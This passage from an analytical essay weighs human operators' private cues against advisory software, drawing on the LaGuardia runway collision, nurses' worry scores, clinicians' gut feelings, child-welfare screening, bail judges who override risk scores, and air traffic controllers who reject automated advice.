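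ASDE-X also lacked the most important information, the clearance to cross. The NTSB's list of the system's data sources does not include what controllers say over the radio. The controller knew about the crossing because he had just cleared it, and about the jet because he had cleared that too. That night he had everything he needed to see the conflict and the software did not, but he still took eight seconds to make the first stop call.

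Another part of the same system worked. ASDE-X automatically turns on red lights in the taxiway when an aircraft is approaching the runway. The lights need only the aircraft's track, so the missing transponders did not affect them. They came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck and stayed on for half a minute. *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* (Funk, 2026) describes them as stop lights for crossing traffic. The truck crew had a correct automatic warning in front of them but followed the controller's clearance, and the preliminary report does not explain why.

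The lights went out about three seconds before the collision, as the truck reached the edge of the runway. The system is designed to turn them off two to three seconds before an aircraft reaches each crossing, which is safe for a vehicle waiting behind the line but not for one already driving towards the runway.

### Why the truck did not stop

The controller made his first stop call when Truck 1 was roughly 400 feet from the runway and moving at about 12 mph, so it had room to stop. The truck carried a driver and a water turret operator. The turret operator told investigators he heard "stop stop stop" on the tower's frequency but did not know who it was for. When he later heard the words together with "Truck 1", he understood, and then noticed that they were already on the runway.

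The order of the words may explain the confusion. In Funk's account, the controller said "stop" four times before he said "Truck 1". He had also just given an instruction to another aircraft. AIN reports that he told a Frontier Airlines flight to hold position. A listener could easily have taken the first few words as part of that exchange. By the second stop call, the truck was moving at 29 mph and was little more than two seconds from the runway.

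The driver of the convoy's original lead vehicle also noticed the danger. She heard the controller clear Truck 1, then saw the jet and called "stop stop stop" over the radio. No recording exists of the channel the emergency vehicles used among themselves, so it is unclear exactly when she called or whether the crew of Truck 1 heard her. She had seen a danger that ASDE-X failed to detect, but someone else had to act on it.

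Better data might not have prevented the accident. An earlier incident at New York's Kennedy airport, which has the same surveillance system, gives some idea of how much time an alert provides. In January 2023, an American Airlines jet crossed a runway without clearance while a Delta jet was accelerating along it. ASDE-X sounded an alert, and the controller cancelled the Delta jet's takeoff clearance five seconds later, according to the NTSB.

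At LaGuardia, Truck 1 began to cross at 23:37:07. If an alert had sounded then and the controller had also taken five seconds to respond, he would have called at 23:37:12, the same time as his actual first call. An alarm might have made him react faster or choose his words better. But a system with a record of the clearance could have issued a warning before the truck moved. In the Associated Press's *Fire truck in LaGuardia crash lacked equipment*, however, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators needed to do more work to establish whether an alert could have prevented the crash.

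Some of the responsibility lies outside the tower. In May 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, had urged airports to fit transponders to their emergency vehicles, but LaGuardia's operator had not done so. Flight delays had pushed traffic after 10 p.m. to more than double the scheduled level. Homendy warned against blaming the accident on a distracted controller when the workload was so heavy. The controller judged himself more harshly. *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports that a controller told another pilot minutes after the accident, "I messed up."

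The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and AVweb described its investigation as still under way in October 2026. In August, ABC News reported in *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* that the FAA wanted to dismiss two other controllers who had allegedly left about an hour early on the night of the collision. Their absence could have affected workload, although two controllers was the standard number for the shift.

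### Knowledge that depends on memory

Controllers have lost track of their own traffic in other incidents. At Boston on 20 June 2026, a false warning light delayed one aircraft's takeoff while another was coming in to land, and the two ended up on a collision course. Cooper (2026) reports in *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* that the controller had forgotten whom he had cleared for takeoff. At LaGuardia in May 2025, a Republic Airways jet had to brake hard during its takeoff run because a United jet was still taxiing across the runway. The controller apologized to the Republic pilot, saying he thought the United jet had already cleared the runway (Fortune, 2025).

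In both cases the controller had information that would have prevented the problem, or could have checked it with a glance. The National Research Council attributes such lapses partly to heavy workload, which makes people forget to check on an aircraft later. It links these failures to runway collisions at Los Angeles in 1991 and St Louis in 1994. It also notes that controllers are less likely to forget a change if they write it down themselves than if a computer updates the record for them. Automation could therefore weaken the operator's knowledge while adding to the information in the system.

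This qualifies the claim that operators' information is indispensable. A spoken clearance is especially useful private information because it lets the controller know where an aircraft or vehicle will go before it starts moving. But it is easy to put into words, and it is a weak safeguard while it exists only in a busy person's memory.

### The near miss at Kennedy

Ten days before the LaGuardia collision, a controller at Kennedy caught a mistake in time. The fullest account is *EVA Air & Air Canada Planes Nearly Collide On Ground* (2026), a post on the aviation blog One Mile at a Time, based on a video about the incident. On the evening of 12 March 2026, an Air Canada regional jet landed and turned onto a taxiway, where it had to wait for another aircraft to leave the parking area. An EVA Air Boeing 777 was due to land behind it.

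The controller saw that the EVA Airlines 777 and the Air Canada jet might get in each other's way. He told the EVA crew to leave the runway one exit further along than usual, then told the Air Canada crew they could taxi to their parking area "once EVA Airlines 777 passes you off your nose". The Air Canada pilot replied, "the 777 is off we can taxi." The 777 was still travelling fast when it took the exit the controller had asked for, and the Air Canada jet started moving into its path. The controller shouted for Air Canada to stop, and the two aircraft narrowly missed each other.

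The readback nearly repeated the instruction but left out the word "once". The controller could have heard it as "when the 777 is off, we can taxi", while the pilot may have meant that the 777 had already gone. Commenters on the blog offered another explanation, that the crew may have confused the 777 with the Aer Lingus aircraft leaving the parking area. They also criticised the controller's wording as non-standard. No investigator's finding settles the matter, but if the wording was unclear, the controller helped create the danger he later averted.

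None of the published accounts says what alerted the controller, so they don't show whether the rescue depended on something only a controller could notice, such as an odd tone in the pilot's voice or the first movement of the jet seen through the window. Aviation A2Z's *Air Canada Jet Sparks Near Disaster with EVA Air 777* (2026), which draws on the blog, praises his situation awareness without describing what he saw or heard. Gadget's *AI tool takes on airport chaos* calls him alert but gives no further detail. It also says that the Air Canada jet was waiting to cross a runway, whereas the blog places the conflict on the taxiways.

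A software alert seems less likely if the conflict was on a taxiway, because ASDE-X exists mainly to prevent collisions on runways. Even without an alert, the controller may have noticed the jet's movement on the system's display, which also shows aircraft on taxiways. In that case he was looking at the same data the software had.

He did have one clear advantage over software that tracks only positions. He knew that the Air Canada jet was supposed to wait, so its first movement showed him that something was wrong. To a system without that instruction, the movement would have looked like a normal taxi until the jet's path began to converge with the 777's. He had also spotted the possible conflict before either crew did anything wrong, so he had a reason to keep watching that jet.

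## The case for the operator: hospitals, process plants and casework

On a ship's bridge or in a control tower, a missed cue can cause an accident within minutes. When hospital patients get worse, they usually do so over hours, and a child's situation at home may stay hidden for years. Nurses, plant operators and social workers also act on cues that never reach their software, but they often have more time to check those cues. Researchers can count how often the cues turn out to be right, and have done so mainly in hospitals.

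### What nurses mean by worry

Many hospitals use an early warning score to spot patients who are deteriorating. A nurse measures vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and each abnormal value adds points. The total determines the nurse's next step, which makes the score a simple advisory system. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Queensland chart on which three points may prompt the nurse to repeat the measurements within an hour and eight require an emergency call.

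These inputs leave out much of what a nurse can see. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Modified Early Warning Score, in which a heart rate between 111 and 129 earns two points and a total of three or four indicates intermediate risk. A patient with a heart rate of 115 and otherwise normal readings scores two, and still scores two if his heart rate rises to 128. His score would be the same if he had also turned grey since the morning and kept trying to climb out of bed.

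The readings are also intermittent. The National Early Warning Score requires them at least twice a day, according to *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, and a nurse may see the patient many times in between. A missing reading can make a patient look healthier. Wan and colleagues gave missing values zero points because nurses often do the same when they add up a score by hand.

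Some hospitals let nurses call a rapid response team, which treats acutely ill patients on ordinary wards, simply because they are worried. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies to find out what worries nurses, and reduced 170 descriptions to 37 signs in ten groups. Many are physical, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin, new pain or a loss of colour. Others are behavioural, as when a patient becomes vague or restless, pulls at tubes or presses the call button more often.

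Nurses also worry when a patient is not recovering as expected, or says that something terrible is about to happen. Sometimes they think the patient does not look right, or feel sure something is wrong but cannot explain why. These last two cues are tacit, but most of the list is easy to put into words. The list also includes changes in vital signs, which are often too small to trigger a call on their own.

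The most subjective cues came from studies that asked nurses how they recognise deterioration. Five other studies analysed calls that nurses had made out of worry, and the recorded reasons were symptoms such as chest pain, confusion and breathing trouble. None of the five listed the patient feeling unwell, the patient looking wrong or the nurse's gut feeling. Perhaps nurses wait for something more definite before they call. Alternatively, gut feelings may lead to calls, but staff write down a reason that looks better on a form.

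Byrne and colleagues analysed 22 articles on worry and found that it depends heavily on knowing the patient. A nurse who has looked after someone for three days can notice that he is quieter than usual, but a nurse meeting him for the first time has nothing to compare him with. They still consider worry poorly defined. They cite one hospital where worry prompted nearly a quarter of rapid response calls, and another study in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were concerned and knew the patient met the criteria.

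Some researchers have tried to turn these impressions into data. In *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) discuss the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale, on which nurses rate signs such as skin colour, gaze and facial expression from zero to two. Once a nurse has recorded the ratings, software can use them like any other input.

### How often worry is right

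Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a sign predicts an outcome. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who had the sign, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who did not have the sign. A nurse who worried about every patient would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity.

In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses in four units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift, and again if their worry changed. A rating of 2 or more meant they thought the patient was deteriorating. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the ratings then examined the records of each case, and at least two agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, or 77%.

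The researchers also counted transfers to intensive care in the following 24 hours. They summarised the results with the likelihood ratio, which shows how much a sign should change the odds of an outcome:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The ratio was 17.8 for a rating of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a rating of 4. The usual risk of a transfer was 0.15% per patient-day, so these ratios imply a risk of 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4 and 5.8% after a rating of 4. Worry was a strong signal, but about 94% of patients with the highest rating did not go to intensive care within the next day. Many of them may still have needed help, since staff can treat a deteriorating patient on the ward.

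A high likelihood ratio does not show how many deteriorations nurses miss. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked patients whose decline did not worry the nurse and never led to an emergency. The nurses' worry could also have contributed to the outcome it predicted. When their worry rose to 4, they called a doctor or other clinician in 98% of cases, and such a call can lead to a transfer.

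Because the nurses could see the vital signs, it is also hard to tell how much their worry added. Their ratings predicted transfers to intensive care with an area under the curve (AUROC) of at least 0.92, on a common measure of accuracy where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers point out that most published warning scores do worse, and conclude that nurses must be using more than vital signs. But those published results came from other patients. A fair test would apply a warning score to the same patients and then see whether worry improves its predictions. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that a Dutch study came closer to this, and found that a list of worry signs improved on calling criteria based on vital signs.

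Wan and colleagues compared models' predictions of death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead for the same patients, using records from intensive care units at 208 American hospitals. They had no record of what nurses felt, so they used the number of observations nurses had entered as a sign of concern.

| Model | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning score alone | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
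| Number of observations alone | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

The combined model more than doubled the share of correct alarms, but some of that gain may have come from training the model on patient data rather than from the nurses, since the warning score used fixed points and a fixed threshold. The number of observations is also an imperfect sign of a nurse's worry, because a doctor may have ordered them.

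Accurate worry helps a patient only if someone acts on it. At the Mayo Clinic, a clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases in which worry had risen to 4. Douw and colleagues found it unclear whether patients do better when hospitals accept worry as a reason to call for help. Evidence of better outcomes is scarce, but Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports fewer deaths in a trial of CONCERN, a warning system that detects worry from nurses' record-keeping.

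### Gut feelings about sick children

Doctors who see feverish children have a similar problem, because most of the children will recover on their own but a few have a serious infection that looks mild at first. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,890 children in primary care in Flanders, with an interest in cases where the doctor felt that something was wrong even though the clinical assessment suggested otherwise.

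The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be severely ill, but six of these later went to hospital with a serious infection. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors influencing the timing of admission to hospital*, acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six but would also have raised 44 false alarms, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 98.7%. About 1 in 560 of all these children had a serious infection, compared with 1 in 23 of those about whom the doctor had a gut feeling. With only six cases, the sensitivity is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 78%.

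Unlike the Mayo ratings, this study separates gut feeling from the doctor's explicit judgement, but not from information that software could have. The feeling often followed a history of convulsions, or a change in the child's breathing or alertness. A parent's concern had the strongest link to it, with an odds ratio of 26.9 in *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*. A doctor could enter a convulsion or a parent's concern into a computer in seconds if the form had a field for it.

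Gut feeling can be an input to a decision rule. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for detecting serious infection in children that checks for four things: gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged 12 to 30 months. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%, so a child with none of the four is very unlikely to have a serious infection.

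Gut feeling did less well in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), a study of 162 feverish children in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga. Doctors recorded their impressions after the first examination and before seeing any test results. Forty-six of the children had serious bacterial infections, a much higher proportion than in Flanders.

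| Whose gut feeling | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish doctors, about children who seemed mildly ill | 33% | 98.7% |
| All doctors in Riga | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| Riga specialists | 39.1% | 91.9% |
| Riga trainees | 60.9% | 74.0% |

The specialists in Riga raised fewer false alarms than the trainees but missed more infections. In 21 of the 23 cases where a gut feeling proved right, the doctor had also noted a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing, so a checklist would have included most of the reasons for the feeling. Feeling reassured was more informative. Doctors felt sure that the illness would pass in 46 children, and 44 of those children had no serious bacterial infection.

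The evidence on whether experience improves these judgments is mixed. Reviewers at the Mayo Clinic confirmed 79% of the deteriorations identified by nurses with more than a year's experience, and 68% of those identified by newer nurses. HealthDay's *Doctors' Intuition May Be Key to Spotting Infections in Kids* reports that less experienced doctors in Flanders had gut feelings more often, but that senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate.

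A much larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, gives the strongest reason for doubt. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children who had seen a family doctor or nurse about a cough. The clinicians felt something was wrong in 20% of cases. The researchers could predict this feeling fairly well (AUROC 0.82), mostly from the child's recorded symptoms and examination results, and crackling sounds in the chest were the strongest predictor.

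Once Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for other factors, clinicians' gut feeling was not associated with whether the child went to hospital within 30 days or came back with worse symptoms. After similar adjustments, clinicians were still more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital when they had the feeling.

This suggests that gut feeling added little to a careful record of the examination. But only 78 children went to hospital, and treatment prompted by a gut feeling may have kept others well, which would hide the feeling's value. The record also depended on a clinician listening to the child's chest and noticing that the child was pale, so software given the same record would still have relied on the clinician's perception, even if it could do without the gut feeling.

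### Running a plant by ear and touch

Paper-makers used to judge their machines with all their senses, and *Memories of a Dying Industry* describes how they moved intuitively between those senses to diagnose a problem. Historians studied two paper-makers, Jim and Gary, at Frogmore Mill in England, which still has its old machinery. The men listened to the howl of the vacuum box and the hum of the boiler, watched the tension of the moving sheet, and touched the paper at several stages to feel how damp it was. If something seemed to be going wrong, they turned a knob or pulled a handle before the paper could break and stop production.

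Automation did not make these skills irrelevant at once. In *Computerized Manufacturing and Sensory Perception*, Bohle, Milkau and Rose discuss workers in computerised factories who were guided by the sound of a machine or had a feeling for certain materials. Sensors can measure moisture, vibration and sound, so a plant may be able to give its software many of these cues. But operators who move from the machine to a screen lose a way of checking the sensor readings.

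The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff saw the same loss in offices, banks and newspapers. In *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981), she found that people could no longer see or touch their work once it moved to a screen. A bank auditor who used to visit branches, talk to staff and examine the books now received figures electronically. He found it quicker in some ways to control things but harder to define what he wanted, because he had only numbers in front of him and had to work out in his head how the system worked.

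Zuboff worried most that people who rely on such a system find it hard to challenge its information when they have no experience of their own to compare it with. Some workers created their own checks. Staff at one bank branch kept filling in paper tickets after their accounts went online, because otherwise they could not be sure the computer was correct. A data analyst recalculated her figures by hand, which nearly doubled the time a report took.

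In one case, bill collectors under pressure from an automated system entered work they had not done. Their managers saw high productivity, but monthly revenue did not match it. Software using those records to recommend which accounts to chase would have missed the false entries, which every collector knew about.

Shoshana Zuboff later studied factories as well as offices for her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, according to her website. Talking About Organizations, a site about classic management research, says she found that workers often benefited from the technology at first, but too many soon lost touch with the job.

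Nuclear operators have long depended on instruments because they can't go and look inside a reactor. In 1998 Vicente, Mumaw and Roth reported on interviews with operators from conventional control rooms and from a modern one with more automation and computer displays. Operators in the modern room had to know more about the interface and had a higher workload.

Operators also need to know when an instrument is wrong. In Fairewinds' *How Accurate Are The Instruments in Nuclear Reactors?*, a speaker recalls three gauges at the Browns Ferry plant in the United States that were supposed to measure the same water level but sometimes differed by a foot or more. Gas can build up in the column of water that such a gauge uses as a reference and distort the reading. Software with all three readings can detect the disagreement, but an operator may also know which gauge has given trouble before, information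 the software lacks unless its inputs include the maintenance history. The example is a recollection published by an advocacy group, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens or how well operators handle it.

### What a caller tells a child-welfare screener

When someone reports suspected child abuse to a hotline, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate. Some agencies give screeners a risk score. Holstein and colleagues say such a score typically aims to predict whether an investigation would end with the child being removed from home. The model calculates it from administrative records about the child and family, without access to the call the screener hears.

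Suppose a teacher calls because a child has a new bruise and is afraid to go home, and a father in a custody dispute calls to report something he heard from a neighbour. If the two families have similar records, the model may give both calls the same score. The screener can ask each caller what they saw, when they saw it and how they know the family.

The screener may also wonder why the father is calling. Judging his motives is risky, because a parent in a custody dispute has a reason to exaggerate but may also be the first to notice real abuse. In the interviews that Holstein and colleagues cite, screeners wanted the interface to show more clearly what information the model had. The interviews do not show how accurately screeners judge a caller's motives or reliability.

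What screeners hear also affects the data used to train the model. The agency learns how an investigation would end only if a screener sends the case for investigation. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 calls look identical in the records. After listening to the callers, screeners send 40 for investigation, and 10 of those end in removal. A model trained on the investigated cases will estimate the risk at 25%. If three of the other 60 would have ended in removal, the true figure for all 100 is 13%. The model's estimate is nearly twice as high because screeners chose the cases using information the model lacked.

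Statistical methods can correct for selection, but Holstein and colleagues point out that they assume people have not used relevant information the model lacks. That assumption is likely to be false on a hotline.

### How the gaps differ

On hospital wards, the most important gap is that no sensor measures signs such as pallor and restlessness. A nurse can often enter a rating instead, though this takes some time. Warning scores also don't account for some patterns in the data they already have, such as a heart rate that climbs within one scoring band. A better model could fix that without the nurse's help.

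Plants can install sensors for sound or moisture, but deciding whether to trust the readings is harder. If records of past faults exist but are not connected to the advisory system, connecting them may help more than adding another gauge. Both the operator and the software still have to infer the water level inside a reactor.

Much of the information that a model lacks about a hotline call is spoken during the call. An agency could record or transcribe calls and pass them to the model, although the model would still have to interpret them. Neither the model nor the screener can observe a caller's motive or what happened in the home before the call.

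The settings also differ in how easily operators can learn whether their cues are any good. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that people learn to recognise patterns through repeated observation and quick, consistent feedback. A nurse often finds out within a day whether a worrying patient got worse, and a paper-maker soon sees the sheet break. A screener who decides against investigating may never find out what happened to the child. Good results for nurses are therefore a poor guide to how well screeners judge callers. Holstein and colleagues cite evidence that screeners avoided some errors by not relying on the score alone. But most research on plants and hotlines describes how people use their cues without measuring whether plants run better or children are safer as a result.

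## The case that operators' extra cues add little

People who hold this view accept that a nurse sees things a warning score leaves out, but they doubt that acting on them improves her decisions. Operators also notice a lot that is irrelevant to the outcome, weigh it differently from one day to the next, and feel equally sure whether they are right or wrong. A formula lacks some facts but weighs the ones it has the same way every time, and on this view that consistency usually helps decisions more than the missing facts would.

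### Meehl and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the argument in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert judges the information about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table based on past cases combines that information. About 20 studies had already compared the two methods on questions such as who would break parole, and the statistical method did at least as well in almost all of them.

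Later research found much the same. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which says that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. William Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis of those studies, published in 2000, found an average advantage of about 10% for the formulas, with many near-ties. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, even though an interview is where they would pick up cues that a formula lacks. A second meta-analysis, in 2006, again found a modest advantage for statistics, this time over mental-health practitioners. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an article on Meehl's contribution, concludes that his reading of the evidence "has stood up extremely well".

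Meehl thought that experts should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a reliable formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a cast up to the hip. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they were very rare in the data used to build it, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%.

A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious. The yacht's presence ahead of the Pride of Bilbao was the same kind of fact. A nurse's feeling that a patient does not look right is harder to check, and so is a screener's suspicion about why a father is calling.

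People too often think they have spotted an exception to a formula. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed research in which experts received a formula's prediction and were free to depart from it. The experts' wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. The reviewers suggested that experts might beat the formula if they departed from it less often, but noted that nobody had tested this properly.

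Defenders of the operator can reply that most of these studies compared ways of combining information that somebody had already gathered. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to shock therapy. Its predictions were much more accurate than the psychiatric staff's, but many of its inputs were impressions of the patients that the staff would have formed, so the scale still depended on human observers. This is a good argument for letting nurses enter a rating of their worry, but a weaker one for letting them overrule the total score.

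The defenders can also point out that a person may predict less accurately than a formula on average and still know something the formula leaves out. Much of the research tested predictions of behaviour months or years ahead, which is a different task from judging whether a ship has begun to turn.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and the psychologist Gary Klein for studying how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for relying on experts' intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert can perceive are reliably linked to what happens next. The expert must also have had long practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because people who have learned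 nothing useful can feel just as sure.

The same job can meet the conditions for one cue and fail them for another. An approach controller finds out within a minute or two whether a crew has slowed down as instructed, and can learn which crews tend not to. A ship's officer also finds out whether another ship gave way. But bad habits at sea rarely cause collisions, so an officer who likes to turn to port to make room may do it for years and take every uneventful passage as proof that it is safe. This might explain why the officers in Window's simulator exercise were so sure of their first action.

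Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to learned intuition, which an operator does not need for plain facts such as a yacht's light or a clearance just given. Their agreement also partly supports operators, since their examples of real skill included nurses who recognised infections in premature babies before blood tests detected them.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an advisory system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 85 cases out of 100. The operator overrides it in 20 of them, which reverses the answer each time. An override gains a correct answer if the system was wrong and loses one if it was right. If e is the number of system errors among the 20 overrides, the number of correct decisions is:

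85 + e − (20 − e) = 65 + 2e

| System errors among the 20 overrides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 (the average if the operator picks cases at random) | 71 |
| 8 | 81 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 12 | 89 |

Overrides help only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the operator overrides. If the system is right in 85 of 100 cases, an operator who overrides 20 of them and catches eight errors has real insight, because the system is wrong in 40% of the overridden cases and only 15% of all cases. But the operator also reverses 12 correct decisions, so the number of correct decisions falls from 85 to 81.

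Improving on a system's decisions by overriding them gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. If the system is right in 95 of 100 cases and the operator overrides 20, at most five overrides can correct errors, and the other 15 must introduce new ones. Even an operator who catches every error ends up with 85 correct decisions. And if there are more than two possible answers, as when a ship can turn by any angle, the operator may correctly reject the advice and then choose something just as bad.

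The calculation weights all mistakes equally, and defenders of the operator can reasonably object to that. An unnecessary turn at sea wastes a few minutes, while failing to notice a yacht can kill three people. If missing a system error is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary override, an override is worthwhile whenever the chance that the system is wrong exceeds one in eleven. The operator who caught eight errors and made 12 unnecessary changes would then be well worth listening to. The same reasoning supports acting on nurses' worry at the Mayo Clinic, even though few of the patients they worried about went on to intensive care.

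Sceptics can answer that a designer could make the system as cautious as the operator, for example by having it raise the alarm at a lower level of risk. A fair test would then compare the operator with such a system.

### Judges who depart from a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, ran this kind of test on bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores this risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommends release or detention. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54%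 of those it recommended detaining.

A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient or strict than its designers. To remove this effect, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from how well the judge and the algorithm rank defendants by risk.

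The selective labels problem arises here as it does with hotline calls, because nobody knows how the defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. But defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned a judge more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this at different score cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate that would result from following the algorithm at each release rate.

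Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than releasing defendants at random, though the second figure is less certain (standard error of 14 percentage points). On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody. The version of the study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

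The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers first compared how the better and worse judges used the information that the algorithm also had, and found little difference. They then trained a new model to predict the judges' decisions from that information alone. Such a model copies a judge's usual policy but leaves out whatever else influenced her in a particular case. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, so the private information they added must have been useful. The worse judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

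Some of the noise had identifiable sources. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

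The better judges are the defenders' best evidence. Their success was more than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. But it would be hard to pick them out in advance. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference. Only former police officers stood out, being about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

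The study is also a poor test of what people perceive. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. The judges' private information was mostly text, such as a description of the charges or an officer's note about mental illness, much of which the algorithm could have received too. The judges also lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, since a judge never learns whether a defendant she detained would have behaved well.

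Research on other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and another in which many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

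### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

If operators override a system because they have information it lacks, they should have no reason to reject their own decisions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment that tested this with 16 experienced air traffic controllers. In the first simulation, each controller dealt with the same conflict between two aircraft four times without being told that it was a repeat. In the second, the controller faced the conflict again and received as advice either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different but equally safe one. The controllers thought that all the advice came from software.

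Operators accepted advice copied from their own solutions more often than advice copied from their colleagues' solutions, and they responded to it faster. But they still rejected their own solutions in 25% of cases.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the reason with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. One possibility was that controllers solve the same conflict differently each time they see it. Ten of the 14 solved it the same way all four times by at least one measure, and the other four did so three times. But in a later analysis, Westin found that the controllers were consistent only in broad strategy, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of the other or behind it. They varied in which way they turned an aircraft and by how much.

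Another possibility was that controllers were prejudiced against software. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human colleague and the rest from automation. In questionnaires the controllers slightly preferred the human, but their decisions in the simulator showed no such preference. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

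These results suggest that a rejection is weak evidence that the controller knew something the system did not. The simulated aircraft received commands by data link, so the controllers could not have learned anything from a pilot's voice, and all the traffic was on the screen. When they rejected their own solutions, they were probably changing their minds or responding to small differences in how the screen presented the problem. Some overrides in a real control centre may be based on equally little extra information, although other operators have the opposite fault, automation bias, and follow a system when they should not.

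The controllers' defenders can reply that rejecting one safe solution for another is not a mistake. In the follow-up study, Westin and colleagues told participants that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for one they preferred. The arithmetic of overrides does not apply when several answers are right. The simulator also left out the radio calls and other signs of non-compliance that controllers are supposed to be good at noticing, so the experiment could not show how well they use them.

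A later European project, MAHALO, trained machine-learning software on individual controllers. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) describe trials in two countries with about 35 working controllers. The software's advice followed the controller's own style, the group's average style or a calculated optimum. The researchers also varied how fully the display explained the advice.

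The controllers responded better to advice that kept aircraft about as far apart as each controller preferred. Matching the advice to the group's average preferences made no difference, and neither did a fuller display on its own. The extra detail mainly helped the controllers see whether the advice agreed with what they would have done.

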